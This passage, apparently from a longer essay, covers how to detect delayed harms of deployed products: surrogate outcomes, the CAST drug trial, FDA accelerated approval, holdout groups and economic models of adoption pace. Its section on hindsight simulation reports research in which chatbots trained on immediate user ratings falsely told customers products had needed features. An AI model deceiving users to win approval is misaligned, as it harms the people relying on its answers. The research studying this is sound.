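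Pupils who do well on quizzes usually do well in exams, but that alone does not make the quiz a valid surrogate. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter criterion, that once the surrogate's value is known, knowing who received the treatment must not improve the prediction of the final outcome. By this criterion, two groups of pupils with the same quiz scores should do equally well in the exam, even if only one group used the new helper.

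The quiz would fail this test if the helper affected exam results by some other route, such as teaching pupils to give up on hard problems. It could also fail because of a hidden trait, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains. Suppose motivated pupils do more practice problems and also do better on exams. A company that estimates the value of practice from old records will attribute some of motivation's effect to practice. An update that gets everyone to practice more will then look better than it is. In the worst case, known as the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate and worsens the outcome.

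Permanent changes to a product are especially hard to judge this way, because they keep affecting people after the early measurement. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) adapts surrogates to such changes. Its method did better than existing ones in two experiments on the Chinese social network WeChat, each with more than a million users.

### The surrogate index

A single early measure rarely captures every way a treatment affects the late outcome, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. They use older records, which contain both the early measures and the late outcome, to estimate the late outcome expected for each combination of early results. This prediction is the surrogate index. They then calculate it for everyone in a new experiment, which records the treatment and the early measures, and compare the treated and untreated groups.

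In the simplest version, the predicted effect is a weighted sum of the early effects. Suppose the weights estimated from old records are 0.5 for quiz scores and 0.3 for persistence (how long pupils try before asking for help), all measured in standard deviations. A new version of the helper raises quiz scores by 0.1 and lowers persistence by 0.4. The predicted effect on the exam is 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = −0.07, although a prediction from quiz scores alone would have been positive.

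The method gives the right answer if three conditions hold:

- the experiment assigns the treatment at random, or the researchers can adjust for how people came to receive it;
- the early measures together satisfy Prentice's criterion;
- the same early results lead to the same late outcomes in both sets of data, which Athey and colleagues call comparability.

They tested it on GAIN, a 1980s California program that helped people on welfare find work. In a randomized trial in Riverside with 4,405 participants and 1,040 controls, the program raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The researchers set the late results aside and tried to predict them from the first few quarters. They estimated the link between early and late outcomes from data on 13,725 people in three other places.

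| Quarters of early data | Early effect on employment | Effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the nine-year result, seven and a half years early. The early effect by itself was nearly twice the nine-year effect, because participants found jobs quickly but their advantage faded.

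However, someone using the index for the first time wouldn't know that six quarters are enough and one is far too few. The comparability condition also failed a direct test. Among people with similar backgrounds and the same first six quarters, nine-year employment was about one point lower in Riverside than elsewhere. Most of the index's precision comes from its assumptions. If the researchers dropped Prentice's criterion, the same data would allow any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points, and if they dropped comparability instead, any effect from −7.6 to +19.4.

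Other tests have had mixed results. *Estimating long term treatment effects* compared surrogate predictions with the results of nine long trials in development economics and found that the predictions were too low on average. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, in which predictions from non-experimental data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. Their specialists found it hard to improve on a much simpler surrogate, the early effect on the outcome itself. This seems to conflict with the GAIN result, but the specialists mostly cared whether a company would make the same decision, and GAIN's early effect did have the right sign, whereas a company calculating a speed limit also needs to know the size of the effect.

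A surrogate index also needs records of people whose late outcomes are already known, so someone must have already waited for those outcomes. Athey and colleagues propose a public library of indices that have predicted late outcomes well. Such a library would help with a new job program, but there may be no suitable records for a new kind of chatbot.

### The CAST trial

For two decades, heart specialists relied on a surrogate that proved dangerously misleading, the extra heartbeats that often follow a heart attack. Hospitals began monitoring for these in the late 1960s. *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes* recounts that doctors saw them as a possible precursor of fatal heart rhythms and gave drugs to suppress them, without evidence that this helped.

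The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing the practice in June 1987. It enrolled patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* describes how doctors first gave patients the drugs openly, then randomly assigned only those who responded to continue on a drug or take a placebo. The drugs had therefore already improved the surrogate measure in every patient in the comparison.

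In April 1989 the investigators stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. By the final count in NEJM Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The drugs were meant to prevent deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, but they raised the risk of such deaths by a factor of 3.6, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*.

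The drugs must have harmed the heart in a way that counting extra beats did not detect, though the investigators could not say how. More early measures might not have helped, since nonfatal problems such as fainting and heart failure were about equally common in both groups. A third drug, moricizine, caused harm quickly. In a later trial, 17 of the 665 patients who took it died or had a cardiac arrest in the first two weeks, compared with 3 of the 660 who did not.

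For twenty years, doctors used a surrogate for an outcome that a trial could measure in less than two years. A company should therefore check how long it would take to measure an outcome directly before looking for a surrogate.

### Approving drugs on surrogates

Regulators still accept some surrogates because patients can die while waiting for better evidence. The FDA began using accelerated approval in 1992 to bring out HIV drugs quickly, according to Fierce Pharma's *'Most' cancer meds approved under FDA's accelerated pathway couldn't prove survival benefit*. A company may sell a drug that improves a surrogate "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", but must then confirm the benefit in a further trial. More than 80% of these approvals are now for cancer drugs. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025) reports that the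 route saves about three years.

Ian Liu and colleagues followed up on 46 cancer drug approvals granted from 2013 through 2017. After a median of 6.3 years, trials had shown that patients lived longer or better in 20 cases, had not shown this in 19, and were still running in seven (Advisory Board, 2024). Some of the 19 may have had a benefit that the trial was too small to detect, but a regulator who accepted the surrogates behind these approvals as proof of benefit would often have been wrong.

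The FDA gave full approval to 29 of the 46, at least nine more than had shown a benefit, and ten were withdrawn. In AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*, Liu's colleague Cliff says that seven drugs received full approval because tumors shrank, which leaves it uncertain whether patients benefit. He adds that after full approval the FDA finds it harder to get trials finished or to withdraw a drug. RAPS's *Study finds use of cancer medications declines* describes substantial delays in some cases between the publication of negative results and formal withdrawal.

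Companies have little reason to hurry a trial that could lead to their drug being withdrawn. Among 102 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs that were later converted to full approval, the confirmatory studies tended to be late for drugs with low benefit or safety concerns. Congress tightened the rules in December 2022. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, companies must report progress about every six months, and the agency has a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug.

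The law's effect is hard to judge because withdrawals were already speeding up. According to Axios' *Fast-tracked cancer drugs often fail to prove benefit* (2024), the time from accelerated approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years between 2013 and 2023. Confirmatory trials can also reveal harm. IntuitionLabs, a company that tracks these approvals, reports that two uses of the cancer drug Tazverik ended in June 2026 after such a trial raised a safety concern.

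### Simulated hindsight

A chatbot's developers could also simulate the consequences of its advice and show them to the rater. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

There are two ways to value a conversation with a chatbot. Its foresight value is the benefit the user expects from it, given what she believes when it ends. The chatbot has influenced those beliefs, so it can raise the foresight value by making false promises. Its hindsight value is the benefit predicted by a separate model of the world, which isn't given the conversation, so the conversation can't distort its prediction.

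Their training loop adds one step to RLHF, the second in this list:

1. A simulated customer has two conversations with shopping chatbots and, after each, decides whether to buy one of three products.
2. A world model, meaning a system that predicts what happens next, reveals the outcome, such as whether the product has the feature the customer needed.
3. An evaluator who knows both the conversations and the outcomes picks the better one.
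4. The researchers train the chatbot on these choices.

In the main task, each product had a price and eight features, such as a television's resolution. The chatbot could see the features, some of which were listed as "not specified", but the customer could not. A language model with 70 billion parameters played the customer, the evaluator and the world model. The researchers trained chatbots about a tenth of that size on 10,000 comparisons.

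They scored the customer's true utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. The table gives the results for one chatbot, with satisfaction also on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Evaluator's information | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.97 | −0.71 |
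| Outcomes simulated by the large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own, smaller model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought a product that lacked a feature they needed. They were almost perfectly satisfied because the chatbot had told them the product had that feature.

Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots on 200 people, who had to find a product with a given feature. Right after choosing, participants rated the chatbots almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the one trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the one trained on simulated outcomes. Once they learned whether their product was suitable, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The share who regretted their choice was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second. Participants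 spent no money of their own and learned the outcome within minutes, so the study supports the value of hindsight but does not test predictions about the distant future.

### Why a wrong simulator can still do harm

Liang and colleagues argue that the method can tolerate errors in the world model because these errors don't depend on what the chatbot says, so the chatbot "has no incentive to distort them". This is correct about deception, but the simulated outcome still depends on what the user does, which the chatbot influences. Training can therefore teach the chatbot to steer users towards actions the simulator overrates.

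Suppose a simulator for the homework helper correctly predicts that 60% of pupils who get hints will pass a later test, but predicts 80% for those who read a full solution, when the true figure is 40%. Training will favor full solutions, even though no reply can change the simulator's mistake. The results with the smaller world model are reassuring only about reporting whether a product has a certain feature, which is much easier than predicting a year of learning.

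A simulation also has to run far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues let each later step count for a fraction *γ* of the one before, and show that after *N* simulated steps the ignored future can still change a comparison by up to

*γ*^(*N*+1)/(1 − *γ*)

times the range of possible rewards in one step. With weekly steps and *γ* = 0.99, a simulation of 26 weeks leaves out up to 76% of the largest possible difference. Getting this below 5% would take nearly six years of simulated time.

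Anything the simulation leaves out can't affect training. In one of the paper's failure cases, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but a chatbot trained with simulated outcomes mentioned only the $950 one. During training, the simulation had revealed only the features of the product each customer bought, so a customer who overpaid would have had no reason to complain. Simulation can show raters known consequences almost at once, but it can't reveal a harm that nobody knows about yet. A simulator built in 1940 could not have shown the cancers that DES later caused.

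### Holdout groups

A company cannot make the real outcome happen sooner, but it can detect it sooner by keeping a randomly chosen holdout group on an older version. In the earlier example, enrolling pupils and ruling out other causes took 22 of the homework company's 52 weeks. If the company has enough existing users and assigns them to the two groups on the day of release, it can save most of that time and reduce the latency to just over 30 weeks.

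A single holdout group shows only the combined effect of all updates since it began. Sigerson and colleagues list this as an open problem, because many long experiments test a product that keeps changing. The homework company could start a new holdout group every 13 weeks and keep each one on the version current when it starts. Comparing two consecutive groups would then isolate the effect of one quarter's updates. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,600 pupils per group. The last quarter's updates will have had little time to affect pupils before the exam, so a small difference there is weak evidence that they are safe.

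Holdouts have drawbacks. Engineers must maintain old versions, and people in the holdout group miss any improvements. The groups can also influence each other, for instance when a pupil with the new helper shares its answers with a friend who has the old one. A feed's algorithm may learn from everyone's data, so a frozen version can still change.

A short holdout can also lead to a misleading estimate of an effect's size. At Pandora, the effect of changing the number of ads was more than twice as large after a year as after two months. At Pinterest, a notification badge on the app first raised daily users by 7%, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%.

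### Asking the same user again

Developers can collect real hindsight instead of simulating it, by asking people to rate a conversation again later. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* introduces a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation when it ends. If a related email arrives later, such as a hotel booking after a conversation about travel, the extension asks them to rate the same conversation again.

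Eight people used it for two weeks. Of their 182 recorded conversations, 71 received both ratings. Trust changed in 40 of these, falling in 32. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT described, then learned it was no longer in force. Another followed a recipe and found the instructions confusing and the meal disappointing.

This study is more a demonstration of the method than evidence about chatbots in general. The fall in trust was barely significant (*p* = 0.045), and the researchers tested five ratings. If no rating had changed and the tests were independent, there would still be a 23% chance of at least one significant result. The second rating came after an average of 44 hours, which is long enough to discover a wrong fact but not to become dependent or lose a skill.

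Users could re-rate conversations by the same procedure after a month or a year, and the British trial of warm and cold chatbots suggests that a month is enough to change many ratings. Re-rating can help find a cause faster, because users judge a particular conversation. It cannot reveal harm that users don't notice, and after a year few people will remember a conversation well enough to judge it.

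### Heavy users and early warnings

Some harms depend on total use, so they appear sooner in heavy users. If pupils lose skill after about 104 hours with the helper, a pupil who uses it for four hours a week reaches that point in 26 weeks, and one who uses it for 13 hours a week reaches it in eight. Tracking heavy users could then reveal the harm 18 weeks sooner.

But heavy users may differ from others in ways that distort the comparison. Pupils may use the helper more because they are already struggling, and those it harms most may give up and disappear from the data. The company should therefore identify heavy users before the update, randomly give half of them the new version, and compare the halves. The result may still not apply to light users. Sigerson and colleagues warn that short experiments already include too many highly active people and can miss occasional users entirely. Some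 delays also depend on age or elapsed time rather than on use. For example, a higher dose of DES would not have made the daughters of women who took it reach adolescence sooner.

A precursor is an early step towards the harm. In the trans fat experiment, cholesterol changed within three weeks, decades before most heart disease would have appeared. Monitoring precursors can greatly shorten the wait when researchers understand how the harm develops, but CAST showed that they may not understand it. Too many alarms can also make a warning useless. In one hospital study, monitors produced 854,901 alarms for extra heartbeats in a month, a third of all their alarms.

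Using a precursor to slow down is safer than using it to speed up. If pupils start asking for full solutions sooner, the company can pause its updates and accept some delay. If they don't, the company should still wait for the exam, because the helper may be doing harm in another way.

### When the surrogate becomes the target

A surrogate that predicts well can stop doing so once a company optimizes it, because it has become another proxy. Athey and colleagues give the example of clicks on advertisements. When ads are informative, people who click are often interested in the product, so clicks predict sales. A company that searches for ads with more clicks may find clickbait, which attracts people who have no interest in buying. Adding time spent on the seller's website to the index would help until the company found ways to increase that too.

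This problem begins when the company searches for new kinds of updates that raise the index. The homework company might start with better explanations, then discover that drilling pupils on the quiz's question types raises the index more. Choosing among ordinary updates by their index need not cause the problem, since a well-fitted index stays right on average for the kinds of updates it was fitted to. Sigerson and colleagues also report that a surrogate learned from one class of experiments, such as changes to notifications, can be very misleading for another, such as changes to ranking, and that surrogates go out of date.

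The company therefore has to keep checking its surrogate against late outcomes. It could do so as follows:

1. Before each release, record the surrogate's prediction of the late effect and how far off it may be.
2. Pick some updates at random for long holdouts. Include some that the surrogate rated as neutral or slightly bad, provided the risk to pupils is small. Otherwise the company will learn little about whether the surrogate predicts harm.
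3. When the exam results arrive, compare the predicted and actual effects in size as well as direction.
4. Check Prentice's criterion by testing whether the version a pupil used still predicts the exam result after accounting for the surrogate. In Riverside, three quarters of early data left 2.4 points of the program's effect unexplained, and six quarters left only 0.4.
5. If the surrogate fails, return to the pace that the full latency allows, and look for the missing route before fitting a new surrogate.
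6. Repeat the check regularly, and whenever the company starts making a new kind of update. Keep at least one early measure that nobody optimizes.

The comparison in step 3 can make a useless surrogate look good. If the group with the new version happens to get more able pupils, its quiz and exam results will both be higher, even if the update did nothing. Over many experiments, chance imbalances like this make quiz effects appear to predict exam effects. One remedy that Sigerson and colleagues describe is to split each experiment's participants into two random halves and measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other.

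Establishing that a surrogate is reliable also takes many checks. By the rule of three, a surrogate that predicted the right direction in 30 out of 30 long experiments could still be wrong as often as one time in ten. According to Sigerson and colleagues, many organizations have too few relevant long experiments even to fit a surrogate.

Even a good surrogate speeds up releases less than its short delay suggests. Suppose each of the homework company's updates may lower skill by 0.01 standard deviations, and the schools accept a total loss of 0.1. If the company relies on the exam, with its latency of 52 weeks, it can release one update every 5.2 weeks. A perfect quiz after four weeks would allow 2.5 updates a week, 13 times as many. But if the quiz misses a fifth of the harm, each update may cause a loss of 0.002 that only the exam will reveal. Fifty such losses add up to 0.1, so the company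 can release at most about one update a week during the 52-week wait for exam results. If optimizing for the quiz raises the missed share to half, the limit falls to one update every 2.6 weeks.

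## Deciding whether to wait or to deploy in order to learn

A surrogate helps only with harms that somebody has thought of. For other harms, a company can hold its product back until more is known, or release it widely to discover any harm sooner. Economists who study AI have recommended both. They disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about where the information comes from and whether anyone can undo a release.

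### The value of keeping an option open

Suppose a school district could close its tutoring center and give every pupil the homework helper instead. The tutors would find other jobs, so the district could not reopen the center. Closing it would save $2 million in the first year. After that, the helper has a 70% chance of being worth $10 million more than the tutors and a 30% chance of being worth $20 million less.

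The expected later value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = $1 million. Closing the center now is worth $3 million, while closing it in a year, with no new information, is worth $1 million. But if the district will know by next year how good the helper is, it can keep the center for a year and close it only if the news is good, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = $7 million.

Economists call the extra $6 million the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and the French economist Claude Henry published it the same year. They were concerned with wild land, which a government can always develop later but cannot restore once it is developed.

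This value does not always justify waiting. In the example it equals the expected loss that waiting avoids (0.3 × 20), so if closing the center saved more than $6 million in the first year, the district should close it at once. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, warn against replacing an uncertain outcome with its average and forgetting that the decision can wait for more information. The district made this mistake when it compared $3 million with $1 million.

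The district learned about the helper by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. In dependent learning, people find out the consequences of a step only by taking it, as when an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil. But biologists can study the plants in a forest without anyone cutting it down, and Fisher and Hanemann thought most environmental questions were of this kind. They added that even when learning requires development, the amount matters. The need to learn doesn't justify drilling a hundred wells if one test well settles the question.

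### Learning as time passes

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applies the argument for waiting to AI. In its model, an economy has many sectors, and each can switch from an old technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology is dangerous with initial probability *μ*. If it is, a disaster reveals the danger at a random time, at an average rate of *λ* per year. Each sector using the technology at that time is stuck with it with probability *η*, and suffers damage in proportion to how powerful the technology has become.

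As long as no disaster happens, people become more confident that the technology is safe:

*μ*′ = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*).

If *μ* starts at 20% and the harm from a dangerous technology takes 20 years on average to appear, *μ* falls to about 8% after 20 years without harm and 3% after 40.

Let *Q*_O and *Q*_N be the output of a sector under the old and new technologies, *g*_O and *g*_N their growth rates, *ρ* the rate at which people discount the future, and *δ* the damage as a multiple of *Q*_N. If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, a sector should switch when

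*Q*_N − *Q*_O > *μλη* [*Q*_O/(*ρ* − *g*_O) + (*δ* − 1)*Q*_N/(*ρ* − *g*_N)].

Deciding whether a sector should switch means weighing the gain from switching today against the yearly chance of a disaster that leaves the sector stuck, multiplied by everything the sector would then lose. The least dangerous sectors should switch first, and adoption should speed up as confidence grows.

Acemoglu and Lensman worked through an example with a discount rate of 4%, an old technology growing at 2% a year, damage of one to five times output, and a 50% chance of getting stuck. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. By the rule above, the safest sectors should start adopting the faster technology sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but the most dangerous ones should wait much longer.

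This surprising result has two causes. A technology that grows faster also does more damage if it turns out to be dangerous, and when future output is growing quickly, a few years' delay loses little by comparison. But the size of the effect depends heavily on how close the growth rate is to the discount rate. With a 4% discount rate and 2.6% growth, the present value of permanent damage is 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or 71 times its current yearly amount. With 3.8% growth, it is 500 times the yearly amount. The 60-year figure is therefore a poor guide to policy, and Acemoglu and Lensman say that the right values are very uncertain.

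They also assume that people discover dangers at the same rate however few sectors use the technology. They argue that people can recognize many misuses before a technology is in full use. This is plausible for cyberattacks, which researchers can test in a laboratory, but much less plausible for a loss of algebra skill, which nobody can observe until pupils have used the helper for months.

Their argument about irreversibility applies better to the homework helper. They suggest that once secondary schools use language models, removing them may be impossible even after the harm to learning becomes clear. Firms will also adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is a "regulatory sandbox", which allows unrestricted use in the less dangerous sectors and bans use in the others until a set date.

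### Learning through use

Gans (2024) makes the opposite assumption about learning in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. The model has two periods. AI brings a benefit *b* per unit of adoption and, with probability *μ*, a larger damage *d*. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out by the end of the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so nobody learns anything without adoption, and full adoption is certain to reveal any harm.

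If people can undo adoption, they can adopt fully, stop if there is harm, and continue if there is not. With *δ* now standing for the weight given to the second period, this is worth

*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*,

which is positive when *μ* is below (1 + *δ*)*b*/(*d* + *δb*). (The draft of January 2024 prints a minus sign in the denominator, apparently by mistake.) With *b* = 1, *d* = 3 and equal weight on both periods, people should adopt AI if the chance of harm is below one half. If they could not learn, they should adopt only if it were below one third.

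The next table shows, for the same numbers, how much of the economy should adopt AI in the first period for an optimist who puts the chance of harm at 25% and a pessimist who puts it at 35%. "In the laboratory" means that tests have an 80% chance of finding a harm, whether or not anyone has adopted AI.

| How people learn | Can they undo adoption? | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | Either | 100% | 0% |
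| Through use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Through use | No | 75% | 46% |
| In the laboratory | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| In the laboratory | No | 0% | 0% |

If people learn about AI's harms by using it and can reverse adoption, even a pessimist should adopt it everywhere. If adoption is permanent, the need to learn makes an optimist more cautious and a pessimist more willing to adopt it. Learning in the laboratory never speeds up adoption, and it can justify waiting when adoption is permanent, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

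Gans's strongest argument for learning through use is that laboratory tests can miss changes in people's behavior. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test and still change how people behave once everyone has it. But such changes can take years, which is a weakness of the model because Gans assumes that full adoption reveals any harm by the end of the first period. If the harm could not appear by then, the pessimist would suffer an expected loss in the first period and learn nothing from it.

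Laiho, Murto and Salmi (2025), in *Gradual learning from incremental actions*, study a less extreme case, in which adoption is permanent and feedback from it arrives gradually. Adopting now speeds up learning, while postponing keeps open the option of staying out. They point out that early adopters ignore the value of the information they create for everyone else. This by itself would make adoption too slow, but ignoring the harm to others makes it too fast, so we cannot tell from theory alone which way an unregulated market errs.

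### An adaptive speed limit

Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a firm decides each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. The technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which at the start. The evidence depends on the scale reached and the time elapsed, and some of it may require both, as when a side effect of deployment takes time to appear.

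The company is more willing than society to take the risk, because it escapes part of the harm or captures a disproportionate share of the gains. Suppose expanding the homework helper is worth 10 to society if the helper is good and −20 if it is bad, and the company would receive the full gain but bear only half of the loss. Expansion would be worthwhile for society if the chance that the helper is good were above two thirds, but for the company it would be worthwhile above one half.

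A regulator could respond with a tax, a fixed ceiling or some more complicated scheme. An adaptive speed limit is a series of caps on scale, one for each period, with these properties:

- the cap never falls from one period to the next;
- each cap depends on what the regulator has learned so far from use and from the passage of time;
- the firm pays nothing if it stays at or below the cap, and may not exceed it.

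The regulator sets the caps by working out how it would expand the technology if it ran the firm itself and had only its own information. For the homework helper, the cap might be 50,000 pupils in the first year. In the second year, it would rise to 200,000 if the exam shows no loss of skill and stay at 50,000 if it shows a loss.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy gives society a better guaranteed result than an adaptive speed limit when the regulator does not know what the firm will learn or how strongly it is inclined to gamble. They also prove that, if the number of possible scales is finite, an adaptive speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace, whatever the firm has done. A firm therefore can't gain by racing ahead in the hope that the regulator will give in.

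The proof of the first theorem starts with the case where the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't. The regulator then can't do better than choosing the path for the firm, so no policy can guarantee more than the value of the path it would choose.

The rest of the proof shows that the speed limit always achieves at least this much. If the firm expands right up to each cap, society gets exactly the path that the regulator would have chosen. If the firm stays below a cap, it must have learned something discouraging. In the example, the company holds back only if it thinks the helper has less than a one-half chance of being good, and society would already have wanted it to stop when that chance fell to two thirds. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the same holds in general, even when the firm is holding back only to keep its options open. The regulator therefore doesn't need to learn what the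 firm knows, since any private information that slows the firm also helps society.

The theorems depend on several assumptions:

- **The firm can't scale back.** If it could withdraw a harmful product quickly and completely, there would be less reason to restrain it.
- **The regulator can observe the scale and enforce a cap.** This is fairly easy for the number of pupils using a helper, but much harder for a model that anyone can download and run.
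- **The firm knows at least as much as the regulator.** The theorems do not cover a regulator that has seen exam results the firm hasn't.
- **The technology is simply good or bad.** A good one brings more benefit at every larger scale and a bad one more harm, so nothing in the model is useful in small amounts and harmful in large ones.
- **The firm errs towards boldness.** A cap can't speed up a company that moves too slowly because it fears lawsuits.

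The model also has only one firm, so it leaves out competition. The theorems don't specify values for the caps, which depend on how likely harm is and how quickly the evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave those judgments to democratic debate.

Besides learning, another reason to go slowly is that people need time to reduce the harm, for example by changing laws or developing safeguards. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold if a bad technology can become good over time. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) examines a society with limited capacity to adjust to AI, and shows that some gradual pace is better than instant adoption if the adjustment costs it saves are larger than the benefits it postpones.

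### More users do not make a harm develop sooner

Gans's argument for rapid adoption depends on more users bringing faster learning. But more users shorten only part of the detection latency, the time it takes to gather enough cases. The harm still takes just as long to develop in each person. This is an inference from the arithmetic in earlier sections, and none of the economists discussed so far derives it.

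In the homework example, a loss of skill takes 26 weeks to show. The company needs 64,000 pupils to detect the rise in failures from 5% to 5.5%, and then another ten weeks to respond. The table shows how enrolling pupils faster changes the latency, assuming that the company enrolls them at a constant rate until it has acted and gives half of them the new version throughout.

| Pupils enrolled per week | Weeks to fill both groups | Latency in weeks | Pupils given the new version by then |
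|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 64 | 100 | 50,000 |
| 4,000 | 16 | 52 | 104,000 |
| 40,000 | 1.6 | 38 | 750,000 |
| 400,000 | 0.2 | 36 | 7.2 million |

Raising enrollment from 1,000 to 4,000 pupils a week nearly halves the latency and roughly doubles the number of pupils exposed. A further increase to 400,000 a week exposes about 70 times as many pupils but saves only 16 more weeks, because the latency can't fall below 36 weeks at any enrollment rate.

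The company could do better by enrolling 64,000 pupils as fast as possible and then pausing enrollment until the results arrive. It would learn almost as quickly as in the last row while exposing only 32,000 pupils. Gans's argument supports the rapid start, and the argument for waiting applies to everyone after the first 64,000.

The right size for the first group depends on how rare the harm is and how much its delay varies. By the rule of three, a company needs about 300,000 users for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 in 100,000, so a small trial followed by a long wait would probably miss it. A larger group can also help if the delay varies a lot between people, because a few users may be harmed unusually early.

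*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models companies' own decisions to adopt AI, likewise finds no general rule to deploy faster or to wait. A limited pilot makes sense if what the company learns from it will still be useful once newer models arrive. This condition is hard to meet with chatbots because companies replace them often.

### What a quiet period proves

How strongly the absence of bad news suggests safety depends on how long harm takes to appear. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, study a planner who increases some quantity, such as carbon emissions, without knowing the threshold beyond which it triggers a catastrophe. The catastrophe happens only after a random delay, and until then the planner can't tell whether it is coming. They compare this to skating on thin ice, where the skater may still have time to turn back between the first crack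 and the moment the ice breaks.

They define the "legacy of the past" as the probability that earlier steps have already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Suppose that one large step had a probability *F* of crossing the threshold, and that the average delay is *τ* years. After *t* quiet years, the legacy is

*F*e^(−*t*/*τ*)/(1 − *F* + *F*e^(−*t*/*τ*)).

With *F* = 20%, three quiet years reduce the legacy to about 1% if the average delay is one year, but only to 16% if it is ten years. A company that expanded quickly last year also has a larger legacy than one that reached the same size a decade ago, even if neither has seen any harm.

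Liski and Salanié show that whether a large legacy calls for caution depends on how much retreating would reduce the damage. If it would reduce the damage a lot, the planner should pull back, wait until enough time has passed without harm to reduce the legacy, and then expand again. If retreating would barely reduce the damage, a larger legacy is a reason to go further, because the planner may as well enjoy the benefits while they last.

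The homework helper probably belongs to the first case, because pupils who stop using it early lose less skill. Liski and Salanié assume that a catastrophe, once triggered, has a constant chance of happening each year. For a harm like the DES cancers, which mostly appeared at least 15 years after birth, the first ten years without a case would be even weaker evidence of safety than their formula implies.

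### How use becomes hard to reverse

Gans treats reversible and irreversible adoption as separate cases, but a product that is easy to give up at first may become harder to give up with use. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models how this could happen. Each person does a task either alone or with AI. Work done alone is worth the person's skill *s*, between 0 and 1, and work done with AI is worth a fixed amount *b*. Skill grows with practice and fades without it:

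*s*′ = *λ*(1 − *s*) when working alone,

*s*′ = −*λs* when using AI.

Occasionally, each person looks at someone else chosen at random and is more likely to copy that person's method if it produces better work. On 2% of these occasions, they pick a method at random instead.

If *b* is between about 0.48 and 0.82, the population can settle into either of two stable states. In one, most people are skilled and few use AI. In the other, most people rely on AI and have lost their skill. People who have lost their skill do worse alone than with AI, and most of those who try working alone give up before they have relearned enough.

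Lambiotte then simulated a temporary advantage for AI, such as a period of low prices. Populations of 10,000 began with *b* at 0.6 and mostly worked alone. Lambiotte raised *b* to 1.2 and later returned it to 0.6. None of the 20 populations stayed dependent on AI when the boost lasted 15 time units, 30% did when it lasted 16, and all of them did when it lasted 17. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, a boost would have to last roughly four months to cause lasting dependence.

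If pupils behaved like the people in this model, they would depend on the homework helper well before week 26, when the first loss of skill appears. A company that deployed the helper because it thought it could withdraw it later would then be facing the irreversible case in the earlier table without knowing it.

Lambiotte did not fit the model to data, so the four months are only an illustration. When skill faded at a quarter of the original speed, the critical period rose to about 37 weeks, and when it faded four times as fast, the period fell to 11 weeks. People in the model remain dependent only because they keep choosing AI. If a school removed the helper, their skill would recover with practice, and most of it would return within a couple of months at the speeds assumed here. Removing the helper would be much harder if the tutors had left or the exams had changed to suit it.

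In the model, adoption is also easier to reverse when people relearn the skill faster, for example through training. Two populations with the same number of AI users and the same average skill can end up in opposite states, depending on who still has the skill. In one set of simulations, a unit of skill held by someone working without AI counted about three times as much as one held by an AI user. A group of pupils who keep working without the helper could therefore serve both as a comparison for detecting harm and as an example for others to copy if the helper turns out to be harmful.

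### Whether a pause deprives researchers of feedback

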